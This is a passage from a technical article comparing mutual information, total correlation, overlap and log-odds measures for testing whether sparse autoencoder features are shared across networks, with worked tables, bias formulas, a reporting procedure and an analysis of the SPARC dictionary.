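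All three numbers still depend only on the marginal counts.

### Mutual information from the four cells

MI compares each cell's share of the inputs with the share it would have if the networks were independent:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ each take the values "fires" and "does not fire", which gives one term per cell. For the table with 60 co-fires in 1,000 patches, the terms are:

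| Cell | Observed share | Share if independent | $\log_2$ of the ratio | Observed share × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0.060 | 0.008 | 2.907 | 0.1744 |
| Only A fires | 0.040 | 0.092 | −1.202 | −0.0481 |
| Only B fires | 0.020 | 0.072 | −1.848 | −0.0370 |
| Neither fires | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.088 | 0.0773 |

They add up to 0.167 bits. The number 2.907 in the first row is the PMI of the co-fires.

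The same result follows from entropies. The joint entropy $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the four cells taken together, which is 0.704 bits here, and

$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B) = 0.469 + 0.402 - 0.704 = 0.167$$

If the networks were independent, the joint entropy would equal the sum of the two separate entropies. It is lower here because A's response carries information about B's. Our uncertainty about B is 0.402 bits, and knowing A's response reduces it by 0.167 bits, or 41%. Shuffling B's firings among the patches would not change $H(A)$ or $H(B)$ but would reduce MI almost to zero.

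### Total correlation for several networks

Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. For $M$ networks, it is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of all $2^M$ cells of the joint table:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_M)$$

$X_i$ records whether network $i$ fires the feature. The formula can also be written as a comparison between two tables, the observed one and the one that independent networks with the same marginal counts would produce:

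$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p_1(x_1)\cdots p_M(x_M)}$$

The two are equal because the logarithm of the ratio is $\log_2 p(x)$ minus the logarithms of the $M$ separate probabilities. Averaged over the inputs, $\log_2 p(x)$ gives the negative of the joint entropy, and each subtracted logarithm adds one network's entropy. The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tables. With two networks, TC equals MI.

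If $M$ networks fire a feature on identical sets of inputs, the joint entropy equals the entropy of any one of them, so TC is $(M-1)$ times that entropy. Three networks that fire on the same half of the inputs have a TC of $3 - 1 = 2$ bits.

*Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (Rosas, Ntranos and colleagues, 2015) compares three of the other ways to extend MI to several variables. In *The Design of Entropic Quantifiers of Correlations and Their Application To Sufficiency*, Carrara and Vanslette (2019) argue for TC by deriving it from the principle that the measured amount of correlation should change only when a change in the distribution requires it, along with some further design criteria. They also show that the result depends on how we group the variables. For example, treating DINOv2 as one group and SigLIP and ViT together as another gives the MI between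 DINOv2 and the SigLIP and ViT pair, which ignores any dependence between SigLIP and ViT.

### Opposite firing scores as high as identical firing

Mutual information (MI) measures how well one network's firings predict the other's, so it is just as high when two networks always do the opposite as when they always agree. Suppose networks A and B each fire a feature on half of 10,000 inputs. MI is 1 bit whether they fire on the same half, which gives 5,000 co-fires, or on opposite halves, which gives none.

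With more than two networks, most of the ways to reach the maximum TC have some networks firing exactly when others are silent. Nathan and Barbosa (2010), in *Network algorithmics and the emergence of information integration in cortical models*, used TC to study how signals spread through a simulated cortex. They note that for $N$ yes-or-no variables, TC reaches its maximum of $N-1$ bits when only two patterns occur, equally often, and each is the reverse of the other. For three networks, there are four such pairs of patterns. In one pair, all three networks fire or none does. In each of the other three pairs, one network fires exactly when the other two are silent, so the three never fire together.

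The simplest remedy for two networks is to report the sign of phi next to MI. Phi is positive for the identical sets and negative for the opposite ones. Each pair of networks has its own sign, so there are three to report for three networks and six for four.

The problem hardly arises for most SAE features, because rare features can't be opposites. If a feature fires on 1% of the inputs in each of two networks and the two sets are disjoint, MI is only 0.00015 bits, compared with 0.081 bits for identical sets. Two networks that never fire the feature together are therefore almost indistinguishable from independent ones by either MI or phi. The sign of the association matters mainly for dense features, which fire on a large share of the inputs.

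### Rare features score close to zero

MI cannot exceed the entropy of either network's firings, so a rare feature gets a low score however well the networks agree. These two features show how misleading this can be:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate in each network | 0.1% | 50% |
| Inputs on which the networks agree | 100% | 60% |
| Co-fire proportion | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Phi | 1.00 | 0.20 |
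| Mutual information | 0.011 bits | 0.029 bits |

Feature 1 fires on exactly the same inputs in both networks. For feature 2, the networks agree on only slightly more inputs than the 50% expected by chance, but its mutual information is two and a half times that of feature 1.

The difference makes sense if we want to know how much we can learn about one network's firings from the other's, averaged over all inputs. On nearly all inputs, we could already guess that feature 1 would not fire. But the ranking is backwards for a researcher who wants to reuse feature labels.

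Typical features are in this low range. The average feature in Ognev and colleagues' dictionary fires at one position in 256, which limits MI between two models to 0.037 bits and TC among all four to 0.11 bits. A feature that fires half the time would reach the same 0.037 bits if two models agreed on just 61% of positions. A few dense features could therefore contribute more than hundreds of rare ones to an average of MI over the whole dictionary.

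### Four features with a total correlation of one bit

TC is a single number for the whole joint table, so very different tables can have the same TC. In these four examples, three networks process 10,000 inputs:

| Firing pattern | Rate in each network | Co-fires of all three | MI for A–B, A–C, B–C | TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B identical, C independent | 50% | 2,500 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B and C identical, A independent | 50% | 2,500 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
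| All three identical | 11% | 1,100 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| C fires when exactly one of A and B does | 50% | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The firing entropy is also 1 in every row, so neither score distinguishes these features. TC does not show which networks agree in the first two rows, or that the agreement in the third row involves all three.

In the last row, A and B fire independently, each on half of the inputs, and C fires when exactly one of them does. Nobody fires on a quarter of the inputs, and each of the three pairs fires on another quarter. Every pair is independent, because C fires half the time whether or not A fires, and the same is true of C and B. But A and B together determine C. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so TC is 1 bit.

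Rosas and colleagues use this example to show the limits of pairwise MIs, which would be the same if C were another independent coin toss. TC detects the dependence, but someone who took a high TC as evidence of sharing would conclude that the networks share a feature, even though they never all fire on the same input.

Sparse features leave little room for this kind of dependence. Suppose three networks each fire a feature on 5% of the inputs and every pair is independent. TC is then at most 0.018 bits, however many inputs all three share, which is about 3% of its value if the networks fired on identical sets. Rosas and colleagues also report that in many practical settings, including many biological systems, most of the TC comes from dependence between pairs. Whether this holds for shared dictionaries is unknown, but a high TC for a rare feature almost has to involve at least one pair that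 overlaps more than expected by chance.

### Splitting the total into parts

MI for each pair can show which networks agree, but the pairwise values don't add up to TC. Their sum is 0 for the last row of the table and 1.5 bits for the three identical networks, where it counts the same agreement more than once.

A different breakdown does add up. For three networks,

$$\mathrm{TC}(A,B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A,B;\,C)$$

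The second term is the MI between C and the combined firings of A and B. The drawback is that the terms depend on the order in which the networks are added. If A and B are identical and C is independent, the order A, B, C gives 1 bit and then 0, while the order A, C, B gives 0 and then 1 for the same table.

Rosas and colleagues describe a third option, which separates TC by the number of networks involved. It finds the least structured joint table that matches the observed table for every pair of networks. The TC of this table is the part that dependence between pairs accounts for, and the rest of the observed TC is higher-order dependence, which shows up only when three or more networks are considered together. In the last row of the table above, all of the TC is higher-order. This split does not depend on the order of the networks, but it requires an optimisation for every feature and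 doesn't show which pair is responsible.

The dual total correlation, another of the measures they compare, takes less computation. It is the joint entropy minus the sum of the uncertainty that remains about each network when we know what all the others did. Three networks that fire on the same half of the inputs have a TC of 2 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit. In the example where C fires when exactly one of A and B does, TC is 1 bit and the dual total correlation is 2 bits. A dual total correlation higher than TC is therefore a sign that the dependence may not be ordinary agreement.

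With three or four networks, reporting TC along with the MI and the sign of phi for each pair is probably enough. That is seven numbers per feature for three networks and thirteen for four.

### Normalizing brings the counts back in

Researchers often divide MI by an entropy to put rare and frequent features on the same scale. Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies gives 1 for both features that fire on identical sets of inputs, whether they do so on 0.1% of the inputs or on half. For several networks, the equivalent is to divide TC by its upper limit, which is the sum of the entropies minus the largest one:

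$$\mathrm{TC}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{TC}}{\sum_i H(X_i) - \max_i H(X_i)}$$

This separates some of the features with a TC of 1 bit. The three identical networks score 1, and the other three examples score 0.5.

Features that fire on exactly opposite inputs still score 1, and so does a feature that fires only once in each network if both firings are on the same input. Unequal counts also keep the score below 1. In the dog and Dalmatian example, if the counts of 1,000 and 100 come from 10,000 patches, MI is 0.034 bits and the smaller entropy is 0.081 bits, so the normalized score is 0.42, the highest possible for those counts.

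A more common choice is to divide mutual information by the average of the two entropies. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) shows that this can reverse a ranking. The paper compares groupings of the same objects with a known correct grouping, but the same problem arises with firings. Suppose a reference network fires a feature on 1,000 of 10,000 patches. Network A fires it on all of those and on 4,000 others, while network B fires it on 200 of the 1,000 and nowhere else.

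| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| MI with the reference | 0.108 bits | 0.069 bits |
| MI divided by the average entropy | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| MI divided by the reference's entropy | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Jaccard index with the reference | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A shares more information with the reference than B does, but A fires so often that its own entropy is 1 bit, which lowers its normalized score below B's. Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the reference alone, which always preserves the order of the unnormalized scores. In their tests of algorithms that find communities in networks, the choice of measure changed which algorithm looked best.

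The drawback is that someone has to choose a reference. A shared dictionary usually has no correct answer to serve as one, so each pair of networks gets two scores. Having both can be useful. For the dogs and Dalmatians, A's firings remove 42% of the uncertainty about B's, while B's remove only 7% of the uncertainty about A's.

A normalized score can depend on group sizes alone. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught artificial agents invented words for pictures, including words that covered two categories at once. Vera first tried to use normalized MI to check whether a pair of categories behaved like a natural one. The check compared whether each picture belonged to the pair with which of ten equally common categories it came from. Every possible pair scored 0.357. A picture's category always determines whether it belongs to the pair, so MI equals the entropy of belonging, 0.722 bits,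 which depends only on the pair containing two of the ten categories. Vera noticed this in an audit and dropped the check. Plain MI was also the same for every pair, so normalizing did not cause the problem, but dividing by the average of the two entropies did not fix it.

Joint selection has the same effect in a shared dictionary. It makes the firing sets identical, so the normalized score is always 1 and MI equals the entropy at the feature's firing rate, which depends only on the feature's count.

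### Estimates from finite samples are too high

Researchers don't know the true probabilities of the cells, so they use the observed shares. The resulting plug-in estimate of mutual information (MI) is too high on average. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that MI can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, any noise in the observed shares pushes the estimate up.

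Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives formulas for the size of the error. The plug-in entropy of a variable with $r$ possible values is too low by about $(r-1)/2N$ in natural units, where $N$ is the number of inputs. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits. For $M$ networks, the joint entropy has $2^M$ possible values and each separate entropy has two. Subtracting the errors gives

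$$\text{bias of TC} \approx \frac{2^M - M - 1}{2N \ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

| Networks | Cells | Bias in bits | Bias with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $0.72/N$ | 0.00007 |
| 3 | 8 | $2.9/N$ | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 16 | $7.9/N$ | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $731/N$ | 0.07 |

The bias is small for the three or four networks in current dictionaries. With four models and 300,000 text positions, it would be about 0.00003 bits, while an average feature in Ognev and colleagues' dictionary could score as much as 0.11 bits. With ten networks and 10,000 inputs, however, the bias is large: 0.07 bits, compared with a score of 0.10 bits for a perfectly shared feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs.

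MI estimates also vary by chance, so unrelated features don't all score zero after we subtract the expected bias. According to a formula in Steck (2012), *Ranking by Dependence*, the standard deviation for two independent networks is about $1.0/N$ bits, which is larger than the bias. About 5% of independent features would have an estimated MI above $2.8/N$ bits. With 1,000 patches, that threshold is 0.0028 bits, far below the 0.167 bits of the feature with 60 co-fires.

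These formulas require a sample large enough to fill every cell, which is rare for sparse features. Suppose two independent networks each fire a feature exactly ten times in 10,000 inputs. The expected number of co-fires is 0.01, so the top left cell is nearly always empty. Averaged over the possible overlaps, the estimate is about 0.000007 bits, a tenth of what the formula predicts, so subtracting the predicted bias would leave a negative number. Steck recommends adjusting the formula when some combinations are missing from the data.

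Rare features are still more affected in relative terms. The bias of 0.000007 bits is 0.06% of the highest MI possible at that firing rate, while the bias for a feature that fires half the time is 0.007% of its maximum. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* found a similar pattern in simulations of neurons that fire at particular places, with a larger upward bias for neurons that fired less often.

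The plug-in estimate fails when there are many networks. If 20 independent networks each fire a feature on half of 10,000 inputs, the true TC is 0. But the joint table has more than a million cells, and the inputs can fill at most 10,000 of them, so the estimated joint entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits. The separate entropies add up to 20 bits, so the estimated TC is at least 6.7 bits. The formula does not fix this, because it would subtract about 76 bits.

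*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same kind of failure on real data, in estimates of how much information the layers of neural networks carry about class labels. The standard correction averaged 0.11 bits in well-filled tables, less than the variation between training seeds. In sparsely filled tables, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, an impossible value. Other corrections also failed there, but they produced no impossible values to alert the researcher.

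Nathan and Barbosa's cortical model had about 90 variables, which allow around $10^{27}$ patterns. They ran each simulated network five million times and saw an average of about 1,700 different patterns per network. The estimate can still be good if the remaining patterns almost never occur, but the sample alone is not enough to establish that.

For a shared dictionary, the safest correction is to shuffle whole documents or images, as in a permutation test, recompute TC each time, and subtract the average from the measured TC. This needs no assumption about filled cells. Jerdee and colleagues describe adjusted mutual information, a version that shuffles single objects. They object that most shuffled tables look nothing like real ones, so the average is a poor guide to how much to subtract when two groupings are similar. The objection matters less for a joint table with four or eight cells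 than for one with hundreds of groups.

### What researchers have computed so far

No published study appears to have computed total correlation on the firings of a shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues use the count, overlap and correlation scores discussed above. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several language models into a common activation space and trains one sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features there. On each input 32 features are active, and the paper compares models by how often they activate the same ones.

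MI does appear in work on single dictionaries. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, computes the MI between whether a feature fires and which of two datasets the text came from, then uses it to choose features for steering a language model. If the feature fires at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ in the two datasets, the formula is

$$H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}$$

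This suits Morise's purpose, because texts in two different datasets have no natural pairing. But if a researcher replaced the two datasets with two networks, the score would depend only on marginal counts, despite its name. For the feature with 100 and 80 firings in 1,000 patches, Morise's formula gives 0.0009 bits, and shuffling B's firings would not change that, whereas the MI from the joint table is 0.167 bits. For a feature that fires equally often in both networks, the formula gives 0, whether the firing sets are identical or disjoint.

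Computing TC for existing dictionaries would take little extra work. It requires 49,152 cell counts for the vision dictionary, compared with 18,432 marginal counts, and 524,288 cell counts for the dictionary for the four language models. A single pass over the paired inputs can produce all of these cell counts, with features selected separately for each network. Every CFP, Jaccard index and phi coefficient can be computed from the same counts.

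## The measures compared on the same constructed cases

So far, each example has tested one or two measures. Scoring the same features with every measure makes the contradictions between the measures easier to see.

Researchers analysing shopping data met this problem when they looked for products that customers buy together. *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* (2004) compares 21 measures of association and finds that they can give conflicting results for the same pattern. It proposes that experts rank a small set of patterns, then use the measure that best fits their ranking. Duan, Street and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting the Right Correlation Measure for Binary Data*, doubt that people would agree on a ranking. Suppose one event raises the probability of a second from 0.01% to 10%, while a third raises the probability of a fourth from 50% to 90%. People disagree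 about which link is stronger, but they agree that a good measure should separate related events from unrelated ones, so Duan and colleagues mainly test measures on that. The same approach works for shared features if we construct cases in which we know how the networks are related.

### Six features and their scores

Suppose networks A, B and C process the same 10,000 patches. The first three features are the arrangements of 500 firings used earlier:

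- Identical: all three networks fire on the same 500 patches.
- Independent: each network fires on 500 patches, without any relation to the others.
- Disjoint: each network fires on 500 patches, and no two networks fire on the same patch.
- Matched pair: A and B fire on the same 500 patches, and C fires on 500 independently of them.
- Nested: A fires on 500 patches that show dogs, and B and C both fire on only the 50 of those that show Dalmatians.
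- Frequent independent: each network fires on 9,000 patches, without any relation to the others.

Where the table gives a single CFP or Jaccard index, that CFP applies to all three networks and that Jaccard index to all three pairs. The last column shows TC divided by the highest value that the networks' separate entropies allow. For independent networks, the scores use expected overlaps, and the overlaps in a real sample would vary around those values.

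| Feature | FE | Co-fires | CFP (A, B, C) | Jaccard (A–B, A–C, B–C) | TC (bits) | TC ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.0025 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 |
| Disjoint | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Matched pair | 1.00 | 25 | 0.05 | 1, 0.026, 0.026 | 0.286 | 0.50 |
| Nested | 0.52 | 50 | 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.067 | 0.74 |
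| Frequent independent | 1.00 | 7,290 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

Every score except firing entropy separates the identical feature from the independent one.

The disjoint feature has a slightly higher TC than the independent one because a firing in one network rules out a firing in the others. Its TC of 0.012 bits is small but too large to be sampling noise. With 10,000 independent inputs, only about 5% of features that fire independently in each network would have an estimated TC above 0.0007 bits. A researcher who counted every feature with a significant TC as shared would therefore include one that never fires in two networks at once. The problem grows with the firing rate. If each network fired on a different third of the patches, TC would be 64% of its maximum, more than for the matched pair.

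The matched features in A and B fire on exactly the same patches, and a Jaccard index of 1 for A and B identifies the pair. The three-way co-fire count reflects almost none of this agreement because it includes only the 25 patches where C also fires, so CFP is only 0.05 for each network.

Firing entropy is lowest for the nested feature, even though its labels work quite well across networks. "Dogs" fits every firing in all three networks, and "Dalmatians" fits every firing in B and C but only a tenth of those in A.

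The nested feature has less than a quarter of the matched pair's TC but a higher normalized score. The formula for maximum TC leaves out the largest entropy, A's, so the nested feature's maximum is the sum of B's and C's entropies. The agreement between B and C contributes 0.50 to the normalized score, and their relation to A contributes only 0.24. If B and C fired on the same 50 patches but had no relation to A, the normalized score would be 0.50 from their agreement alone.

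Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, use this normalization because it keeps scores between 0 and 1. They also propose a second score, which divides the dual total correlation by the joint entropy. For the nested feature, that score is 0.15, because the 450 patches on which A fires alone add to the joint entropy. The two scores are equal for the identical feature and the matched pair, so a large gap between them is a warning that one network uses the feature more broadly than the others.

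For the frequent independent feature, the overlap scores are high purely by chance, and TC is zero.

### Which features would make the list?

Researchers often use a sharing score to pick the "most universal" features to inspect or describe in a paper. The next table ranks the six features by each score, averaging CFP over the networks and the Jaccard index over the pairs.

| Feature | FE | Co-fires | CFP | Jaccard | TC | TC ÷ maximum |
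|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | tied 1st | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Matched pair | tied 1st | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Frequent independent | tied 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | tied 5th | tied 5th |
| Independent | tied 1st | 5 | 5 | 5 | tied 5th | tied 5th |
| Disjoint | tied 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a dictionary contains 1,000 features of each kind, and a researcher uses firing entropy to list the 1,000 most universal. Five thousand features would tie for first place. If the researcher chose among them at random, only about 200 of those listed would be identical across the networks. About 600 would be independent, disjoint or frequent independent features, which no two networks share beyond chance. The list would contain no nested features.

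A list ranked by co-fires would contain only frequent independent features. CFP and the Jaccard index would rank the 1,000 identical features first, but a list of 2,000 would include all the frequent independent ones next. The CFP ranking also depends on the network. The nested feature has a CFP of 1 for B, tying with the identical feature, but only 0.1 for A.

TC gives a good list here partly because all the identical features fire equally often. If they fired only 50 times per network, they would score 0.091 bits, less than a third of the matched pair's TC, and drop off the list. Normalizing TC fixes this but still ranks disjoint features above independent ones.

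Broad patterns depend much less on the choice of score than rankings of individual features do. *The Geometry of Concepts* grouped about 16,000 SAE features of the language model Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired in the same blocks of 256 tokens, using five different scores, including the Jaccard index and phi. All five produced a group of features for code and mathematics, although the groups based on phi best matched the directions of the decoder vectors.

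### Requirements for a good score

Duan and colleagues list properties that a measure of association should have. They treat three, which Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed in 1991, as mandatory:

1. The score has the same value whenever the items are independent.
2. It rises when the items occur together more often and their separate frequencies stay the same.
3. It falls when one item becomes more frequent and the number of joint occurrences stays the same.

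None of the scores in the table meets all three requirements. CFP and the Jaccard index fail the first because both are close to 0 for the independent feature but above 0.8 for the frequent independent one. Firing entropy and TC fail the second, since firing entropy does not change with the overlap and TC falls from 0.012 bits to 0 as the firing sets go from disjoint to independent.

Duan and colleagues add two properties they consider desirable. One is that rare joint occurrences cannot produce an unlimited score. Lift lacks this property. The nested feature's expected number of three-way co-fires is only 0.0125, so its lift is 4,000, ten times that of the identical feature.

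The other is that adding an unrelated item should bring the score closer to its value under independence. The matched pair tests this directly. With only A and B, CFP would be 1 and TC would equal its maximum. Adding C lowers CFP to 0.05 and normalized TC to 0.5, and a fourth unrelated network would lower normalized TC to a third. Unnormalized TC stays at 0.286 bits, and lift stays at 20.

Whether an unrelated network should lower the score depends on what the researcher wants to know. It should if the question is whether a feature is universal, but not if the question is whether any networks share it, because adding C to the dictionary doesn't change the agreement between A and B.

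### Overlap with a sign

Ecologists use the Jaccard index to measure whether two species tend to live in the same places. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) show in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* that a Jaccard index of 0.6 can indicate either a strong positive or a strong negative association, depending on how common the species are.

Suppose there are 100 sites. If two species each live at 20 sites and share 15, the index is 0.6, and the overlap is far above the 4 sites expected by chance. The index is also 0.6 if they each live at 80 sites and share 60, but that overlap is below the 64 sites expected by chance and is the lowest possible.

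The choice of index can change a scientific conclusion. A study of plants on 16 islands off Tuscany used the Jaccard index to compare each island's species in two periods. It found that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands, contrary to the standard theory. When Mainali and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different index, they found the opposite, as the theory predicts.

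Their index is the log odds ratio. For two networks, it compares the odds that B fires when A fires with the odds that B fires when A is silent. With $c$ inputs on which both fire, it is approximately

$$\log \frac{c\,(N - n_A - n_B + c)}{(n_A - c)(n_B - c)}$$

The log odds ratio is 0 if two networks fire independently, positive if they fire together more often than expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. For the frequent independent feature, each pair of networks has a Jaccard index of 0.82 and a log odds ratio of 0. If two networks each fired on 500 patches and shared 450, their Jaccard index would also be 0.82, but their log odds ratio would be 7.4.

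For a pair of networks, the log odds ratio meets all three mandatory requirements. Its main weakness is at the extremes. It is infinite both for identical sets and for a small set inside a large one, so it does not distinguish A and B in the nested feature from A and B in the identical one. It is minus infinity for disjoint sets.

Mainali and Slud (2025) explain in *CooccurrenceAffinity* that an infinite value means the data are compatible with an arbitrarily strong association. They recommend reporting the finite end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval instead. For two disjoint sets of 500 patches, the interval runs from minus infinity to about −2.2, which is clear evidence of a negative association between the networks. For two disjoint sets of five patches, the upper end is about 7.6, so the data are compatible with a strong association in either direction.

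These intervals assume that every input is equally likely to make a feature fire and that the inputs are independent, but neighbouring patches are not independent. There is also some dispute about tests based on the same null model. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* simulated unrelated species at 200 sites and found that the p-values from one such method were far from the uniform distribution expected when there is no association. This may be partly because the number of shared sites is always a whole number, so only certain p-values are possible.

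*Are you with me?*, a study of gene variants in monkeyflowers, combines the log odds ratio with a centred Jaccard index, which subtracts the value expected by chance. Both measures are zero for unrelated items, and their signs show the direction of the association. The centred index can distinguish between cases that both have an infinite log odds ratio. For A and B, it is 0.97 in the identical feature and about 0.10 in the nested one. But it is only −0.026 for disjoint sets of 500 patches, so the log odds ratio is better at showing that sparse features overlap less than expected by chance.

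### A procedure for reporting

Ognev and colleagues describe their measures as proxies for whether a label written once holds in every model. They say they report several because a dictionary could do well on all of them while its labels still failed to transfer. The following procedure combines scores with different weaknesses, so disagreements between them are informative.

```
# fires[m][x] = 1 if network m, selecting features on its own,
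#               fires the feature on paired input x; otherwise 0
# H = entropy in bits

table = 2^M cells, all zero
for each input x:
    add 1 to table[fires[1][x], ..., fires[M][x]]

for each network i:
    n[i] = sum of the cells in which i fires
    report n[i]
if fewer than two networks fire the feature: stop

for each pair i, j of networks that fire the feature:
    c = sum of the cells in which both i and j fire
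    J = c / (n[i] + n[j] - c)
    report c / n[i], c / n[j], J

    repeat 1,000 times:
        shuffle j's record by whole images or documents
        save the new Jaccard index in J_shuffled
    report J - mean(J_shuffled)
    report the share of J_shuffled >= J and the share <= J

    L = log odds ratio of i and j
    if L is infinite: report the finite end of its interval
    otherwise: report L

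H_sum = sum of H(n[i] / N) over all networks
H_max = largest H(n[i] / N)
TC    = H_sum - H(table / N)
TC_0  = mean TC after shuffling each network separately
report (TC - TC_0) / (H_sum - H_max)
```

Yu and colleagues also set their significance thresholds by shuffling, though with only 100 shuffles.

The next table shows how to interpret the results. "Association" means the centred Jaccard index and the log odds ratio.

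| Result | Likely case |
|---|---|
| Similar counts, with high overlap, positive association and high normalized TC | Identical |
| Similar counts, but little overlap and no association | Independent |
| Similar counts, but negative association and normalized TC above zero | Disjoint |
| High overlap and positive association for one pair, but no association for the others | Matched pair |
| Unequal counts and a low Jaccard index, but positive association and nearly all of the smaller set inside the larger | Nested |
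| High overlap, but no association and normalized TC near zero | Frequent independent |
| No association for any pair, but normalized TC clearly above zero | Dependence that appears only when all the networks are considered together |

The last result is mainly a possibility for dense features.

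## Published dictionaries in which counts and overlap come apart

No published study appears to report all of these scores for one dictionary. A few report both a count-based score and a measure of overlap, and the two can disagree sharply.

### Alive in every network, but on different images

The clearest case is SPARC, the dictionary that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained for DINO, CLIP's image network and CLIP's text network. They used photographs and captions from Open Images, a large labelled collection. The dictionary has 8,192 features, and each network can use at most 64 of them on an image.

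In one of the versions they trained, each network selected its own features, and the loss rewarded only reconstructing that network's activations. 85.7% of the features were alive in all three networks, almost the same as the 84.4% for the full method. By this score, the two dictionaries are about equally shared.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also checked whether a feature responds to the same kind of content in each network. For each feature and network, they took the 50 test images with the strongest activations and counted their labels. They compared these counts between networks using a version of the Jaccard index, which adds up the smaller count for each label and divides by the sum of the larger counts. If DINO's 50 images show 40 dogs and 10 cats, and CLIP's show 30 dogs and 20 cats, the index is $(30 + 10)/(40 + 20) = 0.67$.

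The two dictionaries had the same share of live features, but their average agreement was 0.17 for the version with separate selection and 0.80 for the full method. The table also includes the other versions and the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) trained for comparison. "Cross-reconstruction" means the loss also rewarded rebuilding each network's activations from the other networks' codes.

| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Alive in all three networks | Alive in one or two | Average Jaccard of label profiles |
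|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (full method) | Yes | 84.4% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 98.2% | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.17 |
| USAE | Yes | 45.3% | 51.3% | 0.22 |

Cross-reconstruction improved label agreement under both selection rules but reduced the share of features alive in every network. With separate selection, it cut that share in half, so a researcher who decided whether to use cross-reconstruction by counting live features would choose the version with lower label agreement.

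Dead features also affect the label scores, because the averages cover all 8,192 features. If a pair of networks scores 0 whenever the feature is dead in either of them, the average over the remaining pairs is 0.95 for the full method, 0.75 for joint selection alone, 0.43 and 0.18 for the two versions with separate selection, and 0.38 for the USAE. The published standard error for the full method is consistent with this assumption, since it implies a standard deviation of about 0.35 between features, roughly what 15.6% zeros and a cluster of scores near 0.95 would produce. Of the versions with separate selection, the one with the most live features still has by far the lowest agreement.

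### What the label scores can and cannot detect

This comparison is not a direct test of firing entropy, because a feature can be alive in every network with very unequal counts.

The label profile does not directly measure co-firing either. If a feature's 50 strongest images are dog photographs in both networks, the index can be 1 even if the two sets of 50 share no photograph. The index can also be too low. A feature for the colour red might respond most strongly to cars in one network and to strawberries in another, so the labels would differ even though the concept is the same. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues themselves warn that features with a single meaning may not match dataset labels.

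Some agreement also comes from labels that are common. When each feature was named after the most frequent label among its strongest images, more than 500 features were named "person" and nearly 300 "car". Two unrelated features could easily share such a label, so part of the 0.17 may be due to chance. Shuffling the features within each network before comparing the profiles would show how much.

A feature's strongest 50 images are more coherent than its full set of images. In the full method, the most frequent label appeared on 80% of the ten strongest images for a DINO feature, 69% of the strongest 50, and 53% with all images included. Agreement among the strongest images may therefore overstate agreement across all of a feature's firings.

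The USAE's 0.22 probably understates what the method can do. In this experiment it explained only 11% of the variance in DINO's activations, compared with 69% for SPARC, so the dictionary barely represented one of the three networks. Thasarathan and colleagues designed the method for vision models and image patches, and they measured their own dictionary's firing entropies and co-fire proportions in that setting.

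Better label agreement also brought only a modest practical gain. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the shared features to make DINO, which has no text input, locate objects named in a text. The predicted and true regions had an average overlap of 0.143 with joint selection and 0.129 with separate selection.

### How joint selection builds in overlap

Most of SPARC's agreement comes from its joint selection rule, which alone raised the label score from 0.17 to 0.73. Cross-reconstruction alone raised it only to 0.26.

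The rule, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call Global TopK, works in three steps:

1. Each network's encoder computes a score for every feature.
2. The procedure adds the scores of all the networks and selects the 64 features with the highest totals.
3. Each network keeps its own scores for those 64 features, with negative scores set to zero, and drops all its other scores.

A small example shows how this can hide disagreement. Suppose there are only two features, P and Q, and the rule selects one:

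| | Score for P | Score for Q | Choice if selecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 9 | 1 | P |
| CLIP-image | 1 | 3 | Q |
| CLIP-text | 1 | 3 | Q |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **P** |

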